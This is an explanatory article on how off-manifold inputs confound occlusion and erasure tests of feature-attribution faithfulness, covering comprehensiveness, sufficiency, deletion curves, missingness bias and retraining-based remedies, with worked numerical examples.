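# Off-manifold inputs as a confound in occlusion and erasure tests of feature importance

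## What does an erasure test do, and what is it meant to show?

An erasure test evaluates an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction. The explanation identifies the parts of the input that mattered most to that prediction. The tester removes those parts, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The explanation scores well if the change is large. Researchers use these tests on models that process film reviews, photographs and medical scans. The tests are easy to run because they require only the model and its inputs.

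Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take an input and return a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Researchers usually call that probability the model's confidence, although it is only a number the network computes and can be 0.99 for a wrong answer. A network may have millions of parameters, and inspecting them rarely reveals why it classified a particular review as positive.

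Feature attribution is one response to that problem. It gives each input feature (a pixel, patch, word or table column) a score for its importance to one prediction, usually shown as a heatmap over an image or as highlighted words. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. A user with two conflicting heatmaps needs some way to choose between them.

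Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare the others against. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparing heatmaps with evidence marked by human annotators has the same problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road will score worse against a box that a person has drawn around the car. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a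 review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, note that a viewer cannot tell whether a strange heatmap is a bad explanation of a sound model or a good explanation of a flawed one.

That leaves the model's own behaviour as the evidence. Erasure tests examine it with an operation that researchers were already using to produce explanations.

### Covering things up

Occlusion means covering or replacing part of an input and recording how the model's output changes. In the best-known early example, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the model's top answer became "tennis ball". Plotting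 the probability against the square's position gives a map of the regions on which the prediction depends.

The equivalent for text is leave-one-out: delete one word, run the classifier on what remains, and take the fall in confidence as that word's importance. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) defines it in just this way. In symbols, if $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $\hat y$ on input $x$, the importance of word $w$ is

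$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \text{ without } w)_{\hat y}.$$

The score can be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured a closely related quantity, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, on film reviews. One favourable review urged readers to skip work to see the film, and the model gave the correct label a higher likelihood after "skip" was erased.

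Many methods that look more elaborate also work by removing features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 of them, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they turn the results into a score for each feature. The paper connects these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with a case where it is absent and everything else is the same.

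### From making explanations to grading them

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used removal to test heatmaps. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by a heatmap's scores. Then they overwrote the squares with random pixel values, most relevant first, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image, and did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections. If a heatmap gives the important regions the highest scores, the output should fall early and steeply.

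A word's leave-one-out importance is exactly the score that an erasure test would give to an explanation naming only that word. Occlusion removes every feature in turn, whereas an erasure test removes the features named by the explanation being tested. Some studies hide parts of the input both to make explanations and to grade them. Petsiuk and colleagues explain a prediction by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and averaging the outputs, then grade the resulting heatmap by blacking out pixels in order of importance. They grade sliding-window occlusion, a descendant of the grey square, in the same way. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) treat making and grading explanations as one problem, because any trouble with the altered inputs affects both.

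An image classifier needs a full grid of pixels, so a tester who removes some must put something in their place, called the replacement value. For images it may be black, a constant grey, the average colour of the data set, random noise or a blurred copy of the original. For text, the tester can substitute a special mask token or a vector of zeros, or can delete the word and close the gap. For a column in a table, the column's average is a common choice. The choice changes the altered input and so, in general, the score. Petsiuk and colleagues used constant values to remove pixels, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. When they restored pixels, they started from a blurred image, because a sharp-edged fragment on a blank canvas can itself look like an object.

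### The scores

Let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation ranks highest. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features replaced, and $x_R$ for the input in which only those features survive. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets, define two scores that have since become common currency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\setminus R})_{\hat y}$$

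$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_R)_{\hat y}$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when all the other features are removed. Lower is better, because if the top-ranked features contain enough of the evidence, the model should make much the same prediction from them alone. Both scores depend on how many features count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that human annotators marked in each data set, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

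Work on images more often uses curves. For a deletion curve the tester removes pixels in order of claimed importance and plots the probability against the fraction removed. If $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the probabilities after each of $n$ equal steps, the area under the curve is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2},$$

and a small area is good, since it means an early collapse. An insertion curve runs the other way, from a blank or blurred image towards the original, and there a large area is good. Under the deletion test Petsiuk and colleagues gave sliding-window occlusion 0.142 on one standard image classifier and their own method 0.108. Samek and colleagues report the average fall over all the steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve. It equals the starting output minus the average height of the curve, so it carries nearly the same information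 with the sign reversed.

These scores are hard to interpret in isolation, because removing a fifth of the words from a review will usually change a classifier's output somewhat, whichever words they are, and some models are more easily affected than others. The control is therefore a random ranking of the features, which a useful explanation has to beat. On the film reviews in ERASER, LIME clearly beat it, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random rankings. On a fact-checking data set in the same benchmark, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 for random rankings, and the two tied at 0.122 on sufficiency. The 0.037 is therefore hardly evidence in favour of attention, though without the control it might have been taken for weak evidence.

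### A worked example

In an example with invented probabilities, a classifier gives the one-line film review "Not dull, and beautifully shot" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The tester removes words by deleting them, and each explanation may name only one word.

| Word | P(positive) without it | Comprehensiveness | P(positive) with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
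| dull | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| and | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| beautifully | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| shot | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Average (random choice) | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

According to explanation A, the decisive word is "not". Deleting it leaves "dull, and beautifully shot" and lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. With only "not" as input, the probability is 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.60. According to explanation B, the decisive word is "beautifully". Deleting it lowers the probability to 0.70, so comprehensiveness is 0.20. With only "beautifully" as input, the probability is 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.02.

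So A does better on comprehensiveness and B does better on sufficiency. A random choice would score 0.16 on comprehensiveness and 0.44 on sufficiency, so B's comprehensiveness of 0.20 is only a little better than chance, and A's sufficiency of 0.60 is worse. The two scores disagree because "not" matters only when "dull" is also present. Such disagreement is possible beyond this invented example. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a tester who reports only one score has partly decided in advance which explanation will win.

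### Who uses these tests now

Researchers still routinely use erasure scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, call comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard metrics and apply them to image models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the same pair to test whether explanations of a language model stay faithful after some of its attention layers are removed. It chose them because, in an earlier comparison with four other measures, they tended to favour the more faithful explanations and took little compute. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses deletion and insertion curves, and reports the highest insertion score for its own method on two image models.

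These tests are also used in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to several kinds of heatmap for breast MRI. *GRAPE* (2026) applies them to 200 chest X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis, replacing deleted pixels with the average colour value. Its curves were inconclusive because both models being compared stayed confident through almost all of the deletion, and the differences were well within the noise. Plain leave-one-out is also still used. *AISA* (2026), a safety tool for highway construction, uses it to show which words in an accident narrative led to a classification.

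### What the test takes for granted

In the worked example, the tester scored explanation B by giving the classifier "Not dull, and shot", and then the single word "beautifully". Hardly anybody writes reviews like that, and a photograph with a fifth of its squares full of random pixels is even more unusual.

A model's training distribution is the population of inputs from which its training examples came, including how common each kind of input is. The data manifold is the very small region that these inputs occupy within the space of all possible inputs. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and someone could pick those numbers at random for a lifetime and see only static. Photographs of dogs lie close to other photographs of dogs that differ slightly in light or angle, so researchers picture them as forming a thin surface, which mathematicians call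 a manifold. An off-manifold input, or out-of-distribution input, is one unlike those the training distribution produces.

The term "off-manifold" has been used in the field for as long as erasure tests have. Samek and colleagues applied it to whole photographs from one collection, shown to a classifier trained on another, where one kind of heatmap did worse than a random ranking. The term also fits many of the inputs that erasure tests create, and Sarpong and Commey list off-manifold perturbations among the common ways attributions go wrong.

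Mill's method of difference requires the two cases to differ in only one respect. An erasure test therefore tacitly assumes that replacing a feature removes its information and does nothing else. If that assumption holds, the fall of 0.45 in the example is the contribution of "not". The assumption often fails, and then some unknown share of the fall is the model's response to an unfamiliar string of words, but the test still counts that share as importance.

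## Why can removing irrelevant features lower a predicted probability?

A classifier returns a probability for any input of the right size and format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Erasure tests depend on the probabilities for these unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary training does nothing to make them meaningful. The probability can therefore fall when a tester removes features that carried no evidence for the prediction.

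### Where training leaves the output open

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on the training examples. Inputs unlike any of those examples don't contribute to that error, so training shapes the network's output on them only as a side effect. That output depends partly on the parameters' random initial values and partly on settings the designer chose for other reasons.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane and a classifier that draws a boundary between them. Near the points, the data determine where the boundary runs. Farther away, its position depends more on arbitrary factors such as the initial parameters. Suppose a tester "removes" the vertical coordinate by setting it to zero for every point. This moves the points into a region where there were no data, and many land on the wrong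 side of the boundary. Accuracy drops sharply, and the tester concludes that the vertical coordinate was the key feature.

Hase and colleagues give an example from language. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Since every input is one word long, the altered input is always a lone mask token, which resembles no example in the dictionary. If the model gives that token a 0.7 probability of being positive, removing "wonderful" lowers the probability of the predicted label by at most 0.3, whereas removing "dreadful" can lower it by up to 0.7. Another training run might fit the dictionary equally well but give the mask token a 0.3 probability of being positive, and then the negative words would look less important.

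### Lost information and the off-manifold effect

The fall in an erasure test can be split into two parts. Let $S$ be the set of features that the tester keeps, $x_S$ their values, $b$ the replacement for everything else, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_S, b) = \big[f(x) - E(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S)\big] + \big[E(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S) - f(x_S, b)\big].$$

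The term that appears in both brackets is a conditional expectation. It is the model's average output over all the realistic inputs that share the kept features $x_S$, meaning those the training distribution can produce, with common inputs given more weight than rare ones. The first bracket is therefore the effect of losing the information in the removed features. The second is the off-manifold effect, the further change from feeding the model one particular artificial input instead of the realistic ones.

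In the invented film review, deleting "not" before "dull" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.45. Suppose that real reviews with some other word or none in that position ("rather dull", "never dull") get 0.65 on average. Then 0.25 of the fall is lost information and 0.20 is the off-manifold effect. If the tester had used a mask token and the model had returned 0.75, the fall would have been only 0.15, made up of the same 0.25 of lost information and an off-manifold effect of −0.10. So the effect can exaggerate a feature's importance or hide it. (The first part can be negative too, when the removed feature was evidence against the prediction.)

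The split rests on a distinction drawn by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They study Shapley values, which score a feature by its average effect when it joins every possible combination of the other features. The standard way to compute them fills the gaps with values from other, randomly chosen examples and ignores whether those values fit with the features that remain. Frye and colleagues compare that practice with one that draws only values compatible with the remaining features, which gives the conditional expectation above. They also show what the conditional expectation becomes for an ideal model, one whose outputs equal the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Writing $x'$ for the possible values of the missing features,

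$$\int p(x' \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x')\, dx' = p(y \mid x_S).$$

For such a model, the first bracket equals $p(y\mid x) - p(y \mid x_S)$, which depends only on how informative the removed features are about the label. A model trained on the kept features alone would also approximate $p(y \mid x_S)$, so retraining is one way to estimate the first bracket. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features about drug use. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the resulting importance scores agreed with those computed from conditional expectations for a single model.

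With ten yes-or-no features, a researcher can look up the respondents who share a given set of answers. This doesn't work for photographs, because no two match exactly on half their pixels. For images and text, the split explains what goes into the score, but researchers can't measure the two parts directly, and most of the evidence below comes from indirect attempts to separate them.

Frye and colleagues also built a case in which the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector trained on these data made no mistakes. The correct explanation for any outlier is the first five features, but the standard Shapley computation failed to rank those five on top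 in a quarter of cases when noise was low and in two thirds when it was highest. The computation mixes features from different data points, and the detector flags mixtures of zeros and ones, so it reported outliers that the computation itself had created.

### Models that agree on all the data

The smallest possible example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. They are always equal in the data, so removing one loses no information. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The main comparison is between the first two models below, and the other two show how much the result can vary.

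| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Fall when $x_2$ goes from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4)$ | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| $\sigma(8x_1 - 4)$ | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |
| $\sigma(8x_2 - 4)$ | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
| $\sigma(12x_1 - 4x_2 - 4)$ | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.000 | −0.018 |

The two models give the same outputs on real inputs, so more data from the same source would not distinguish them. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the first model's prediction from 0.982 to 0.5 and leaves the second's at 0.982. The expected prediction given $x_1 = 1$ is 0.982 for both models, because every real input with $x_1 = 1$ also has $x_2 = 1$. Removing $x_2$ therefore loses no information, and the first model's drop is entirely an off-manifold effect.

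Any pair of weights that adds up to 8 fits the data equally well. Plain gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts both weights identically at every step because the two features are always equal. Any difference between the weights at the random start therefore remains at the end. If the first weight started out larger than the second by $\delta$, the finished model returns $\sigma(\delta/2)$ at (1, 0), so the random start alone determines the erasure score of $x_2$. Many designers also add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the two weights together and moves the score towards 0.482.

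The example shows that a score can be positive even when no information was lost. One could still argue that 0.482 correctly describes the first model, since that model does put weight on $x_2$. This argument is part of a wider dispute over whether conditional expectations are the right standard for an explanation.

Frye and colleagues generalise this example. If $n$ features arise from $d$ underlying causes, the data satisfy $n - d$ equations, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ here. Adding multiples of those equations to a model's inputs leaves its output on real data unchanged but can change its output elsewhere in almost any way. They demonstrated this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. After extra training that penalised dependence on sex, the network still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but its standard Shapley value for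 sex was zero. Scores computed from realistic inputs were similar before and after this training. A firm could use the same method to conceal its use of a sensitive attribute.

This can happen even when features are not exact copies of each other. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated data with 16 features that all contained a shared noise signal. Only four also contained a trace of the quantity that determined the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed the twelve uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

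The twelve features carry no information about the label, but they carry a lot about the noise in the other four, and the fitted linear model uses them to subtract that noise. Overwriting them with a constant disrupts the subtraction. A refitted model does just as well without the twelve because it can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as an error of the test, because the test rewards a completely wrong ranking. That is fair if importance means information about the label, but less clearly so if it means what the original model relied on.

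### When the mask looks like something

In image classifiers, the output for an off-manifold input is often less accidental than the discussion so far suggests, because the replacement for the removed features resembles something the model has learned to recognise.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half the patches blacked out, the network's predictions had shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. "Crossword puzzle" is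 a sensible answer given what the network had learned, because ImageNet has a class for crossword puzzles and a grid of scattered black squares looks like one.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias: a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way absent features are represented. They measured it in three ways. One was class entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes. If $p_k$ is the share of images that the model assigns to class $k$, the entropy is

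$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is about 6.9 when 1,000 classes are equally common and 0 when every image gets the same answer. ImageNet's classes are balanced, so a good classifier starts near the top of that range. ResNet-50's entropy fell severely as black patches accumulated, whether they covered random, prominent or unimportant parts of the image.

Jain and colleagues also counted how often the predicted class changed. Removing the least relevant patches first should leave most predictions unchanged, at least initially, but ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even then. Of the three measurements, this one bears most directly on the question of irrelevant features. However, they judged relevance using a heatmap of ResNet-50's own sensitivities, which they describe as a rough heuristic, so some of the "least relevant" patches may have mattered to the network.

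Finally, Jain and colleagues took the images whose prediction had changed and measured how similar the new class was to the old one. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so that two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a crossword are far apart. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones. Lost information alone would be more likely to cause confusion between similar classes, such as a terrier and a spaniel.

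Jain and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced black with the data set's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel, so the choice of black does not explain the effect. Blurring produced less bias, but it also removed less information, and a person could still roughly recognise some fully blurred images. Very large patches weakened the effect without eliminating it. Several other convolutional networks behaved similarly.

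*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on images filled entirely with the replacement value. If the replacement were neutral, a classifier should assign about equal probability to every class. For most of the replacements tested, the classifier confidently predicted one class instead. Grey or black may look empty to a person, but it works as evidence for some class in these models.

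Picard and colleagues also measured how far altered images lay from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the usual replacements, those that removed information most effectively also pushed images furthest away. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated on out-of-distribution images, because an insertion curve begins with an image made entirely of replacement content. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, where the images were still fairly close to the training data. This suggests the problem is less severe for deletion, but closeness by this measure does not guarantee sensible output, and Jain and colleagues saw predictions change even at early steps.

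### Content, colour and shape

Covering part of an image hides its content, but it also introduces a new colour and a new shape. An erasure test is supposed to measure only the effect of hiding the content. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to vary the treatment of the covered region without changing the network's weights.

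Balasubramanian and Feizi call their technique layer masking. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the previous one. At every layer, they pad the edge of the hidden area with averages of the visible values next to it, so that the filters do not react to an artificial border. They also carry a record of the hidden area from layer to layer and discard whatever depends on that area alone. The final stage averages over visible positions only. The network therefore treats the hidden area as missing rather than as a black object in the image.

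They then removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs in three orders and recorded ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over the whole removal process. "Salient" here means important according to a separate collection of annotated heatmaps. A lower average means that accuracy fell faster.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.484 |
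| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.703 |

With black patches, random removal did more damage than removing the most important regions first. By the logic of a deletion test, this would mean that a random ranking identifies the important parts of a photograph better than the annotated heatmaps do. Layer masking reversed the order, although the weights and the hidden pixels were the same. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the reversal to the shape of the blacked-out area. Random patches are scattered and look like a maze or a crossword, whereas salient patches are adjacent and form a blob. When they instead blacked out irregular segments that followed the image's own contours, removing the most salient segments first did more damage than removing segments at random (0.124 versus 0.395, where lower means more damage).

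This result weakens the random-ranking control that erasure tests rely on. Comparing an explanation with a random ranking cancels the off-manifold effect only if the effect is the same for both. Here it was much larger for the random ranking, because scattered and clustered patches are off-manifold in different ways.

A mask's shape and colour can also raise the predicted probability. In another experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the whole object with a mask that followed its outline. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisk, accuracy fell much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking. A black patch shaped like sunglasses on a face is good evidence of sunglasses. To check that the outline was responsible, they cut each mask into quarters and swapped diagonally opposite quarters, which destroyed the shape but kept the covered area and colour the same. Layer masking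 gave the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, as expected if scrambling kept the network from using the outline as a clue.

Some birds showed the opposite pattern. Under a black mask, the network often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. A tester would therefore overestimate the importance of the covered bird but underestimate the importance of the sunglasses. Both errors come from the same replacement value on the same network, so no single correction for the effect of black would fix both.

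### Leaving patches out altogether

Convolutional networks need a full grid of pixels, but a vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a token (a list of numbers that also records the patch's position), and processes the tokens as a set. A tester can therefore drop the tokens for the unwanted patches without replacing them.

Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements on a small vision transformer, ViT-S, which has 22 million parameters to ResNet-50's 26 million. As they removed tokens, its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. For most images, the predicted class stayed the same even after large parts of the image were removed. When it did change, the new class was usually related to the old one; the flatworm image, for example, was classified as either a flatworm or a sea slug.

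They also removed people from photographs in MS-COCO, where one image can have several labels, and checked whether the model still predicted the same labels for the other objects. The transformer's remaining labels changed less than ResNet-50's. A person is real evidence for some objects, such as a skateboard, so even a perfect removal method would change some labels. But they removed the same people for both models, so ResNet-50's larger change is suspicious.

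*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) contains more such pairs. With parts of the image masked, ResNet-50 classified a panda as a soccer ball, a hen as a spotlight and a brambling (a small finch) as a crossword puzzle. Vision transformers classified all three correctly when the corresponding tokens were dropped. These examples were selected, so they do not show how common such errors are, but they do show that the visible part of each image was enough to identify the animal.

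Token dropping explains only part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer as well, it still suffered much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens gave a further improvement. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the type of network. An image with tokens removed can also be off-manifold. An ordinary vision transformer trains on complete sets of tokens, 196 for a standard image, so a set of 98 is as absent from its training data as a half-black photograph is from ResNet-50's. Kang and colleagues say that an image with tokens removed stays within the model's natural input space, but this is true only in the sense that the model can process it. A model can still give a sensible answer for an off-manifold input, but only measurement can show which inputs get one.

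### Removing nine-tenths of the pixels

Researchers most often cite Hooker and colleagues for the size of the problem. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the usual way, and it classified 76.68% of clean test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They then trained new networks of the same design on images altered in the same way. These networks reached 63.53% on similarly altered test images, averaged over five training runs.

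The third number shows that the surviving tenth of the pixels still held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Lost information therefore accounts for about 13 at most of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the other 63 reflect that network's inability to handle images of this kind. A tester who saw only the first two numbers would think that the missing pixels contained almost all the useful information.

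Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, it is impossible to separate the quality of a feature ranking from the damage done by modifying the input, so they built a test called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) cites ROAR for the same argument, that the drop in a deletion test conflates importance with distribution shift.

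The gap is limited evidence for any particular explanation. The retrained networks are different models and may have learned to use features that the original largely ignored, such as broad patches of colour, so their success does not show what the original relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Balasubramanian and Feizi partly address it with a test that involved no retraining. With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy after half of the image patches were removed at random. This suggests that the original weights could use the information in the remaining patches, although layer masking does change the computation around those weights.

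The experiment also removes an extreme share of the input. Samek and colleagues overwrote only about 16% of each image, and comprehensiveness tests often remove only a few words. We can't infer from a 63-point gap at 90% removal how much of the fall at 5% is spurious. A large off-manifold effect also doesn't necessarily change the ranking of explanations, because an effect that lowered every explanation's score equally would leave their order intact.

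### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express missingness bias as a single number. Run the model on clean inputs and let $P_k$ be the share that it assigns to class $k$. Then remove features at random from each input, run the model again, and let $P'_k$ be the new share. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions,

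$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_k P'_k \ln \frac{P'_k}{P_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the share of predictions in each class is unchanged, and it grows as the model assigns more of the altered inputs to classes it rarely predicted on clean inputs. Suppose a model labels 60% of clean scans "tumor" and 40% "healthy", and after random masking labels 10% "tumor" and 90% "healthy". The divergence is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.4)$, or about 0.55. When the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the divergence simplifies to $\ln K - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predictions on altered inputs. On a balanced collection such as ImageNet, the divergence is therefore nearly the same as the loss of entropy that Jain and colleagues observed.

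The measure does not isolate the off-manifold part of the fall. A perfect classifier that had lost all its evidence would always predict the most common class. In the example it would label every scan "tumor", giving a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51, even though this would be the right response to the missing information. The measure can also miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed as many labels from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor", the share of each label would stay the same and the bias would be zero. The measure works best as a warning sign, and is more convincing when the evidence for the original class is still clearly present.

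Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer to detect tumors in brain scans, and it correctly labelled one scan "tumor". It gave the same answer when they left only some of the relevant patches visible. When they blacked out patches away from the tumor, the answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumor was still in view. Masking generally pushed the model's predictions towards "healthy", including when the researchers avoided the central patches most likely to contain a tumor. It had this effect even though the background of a brain scan is often already black.

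An erasure test would give a high score to an explanation that named those irrelevant patches, because removing them sharply lowered the model's confidence in "tumor" and comprehensiveness measures that drop. On a scan of a healthy brain, the same bias would tend to leave "healthy" as the answer whatever the tester masked, so even a good explanation would get a low score. The average score over a set of scans would then depend partly on how many of the patients were ill.

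Missingness bias also affects models of text and tables. Sridhar and colleagues measured it in a language model that answered medical questions, where they replaced words with a placeholder string, and in decision-tree models of medical tables, where they replaced values with the column average. Using the tree software's built-in support for missing values, which seems comparable to dropping tokens, made the bias worse on two of the three tables. They found that a small correction to the model's outputs reduces much of the bias. They also found that the bias depends strongly on the fraction of features removed, so the size of the distortion changes from point to point along a deletion curve.

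## Can the confound change which explanation looks best?

A distorted score can still pick the right explanation, because the choice between two heatmaps depends only on the difference between their scores. Each score is the sum of lost information and the off-manifold effect. Let $I_A$ and $O_A$ be those two parts of explanation A's comprehensiveness, averaged over the test inputs, and let $I_B$ and $O_B$ be the same for explanation B. Then

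$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = (I_A - I_B) + (O_A - O_B).$$

If the off-manifold effect is the same for explanations A and B, the one that removes more information ranks higher. The order reverses when A removes more information but B's off-manifold effect exceeds A's by more than that difference. As an invented example, suppose A names one solid region and B names scattered pixels. Removing A's region lowers the model's score by 0.35, with 0.30 from lost information and 0.05 from the off-manifold effect. Removing B's pixels lowers it by 0.45, with 0.10 from lost information and 0.35 from the off-manifold effect. B ranks higher, although its pixels held only a third as much information as A's region.

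The off-manifold effect can also hide a difference between explanations. A probability can't fall below zero, so if covering any fifth of an image drives the output almost to zero, every explanation gets about the same score. Whether the confound matters for a comparison depends on how the off-manifold effect varies with the features the tester removes.

### Scattered pixels against a solid region

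Methods for explaining image classifiers produce heatmaps with different textures. Grad-CAM works from one of the network's last layers and produces a few smooth blobs, so its top-ranked pixels form a solid patch. Saliency, the plain gradient, scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it, and its top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared six methods with a random ranking by masking pixels in ImageNet photographs. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, masking random pixels lowered the output faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The random ranking's advantage was clearest early and shrank as more pixels were masked. The gradient and two related methods, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, did best throughout. These three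 pick out isolated pixels, as a random ranking does, whereas the other three pick out adjacent pixels.

Wang and Wang tested whether the three winners really are more faithful. They took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000 in the image, and masked a random selection of them. This did more damage than masking the same number of pixels in Grad-CAM's order or at random across the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order peaked when they had masked about half of the set, which leaves the region finely speckled.

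Lost information doesn't easily explain this. Grad-CAM ranked the speckled pixels as less important than those in the solid patch, and most of the missing pixels still had visible neighbours of similar colour. But a speckled mask also spreads over more of the object than a solid patch with the same number of pixels, and Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change how isolated the pixels were without also changing the area covered. Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment with layer masking provides cleaner evidence, because the same hidden patches gave opposite orderings depending on how the network handled the gaps.

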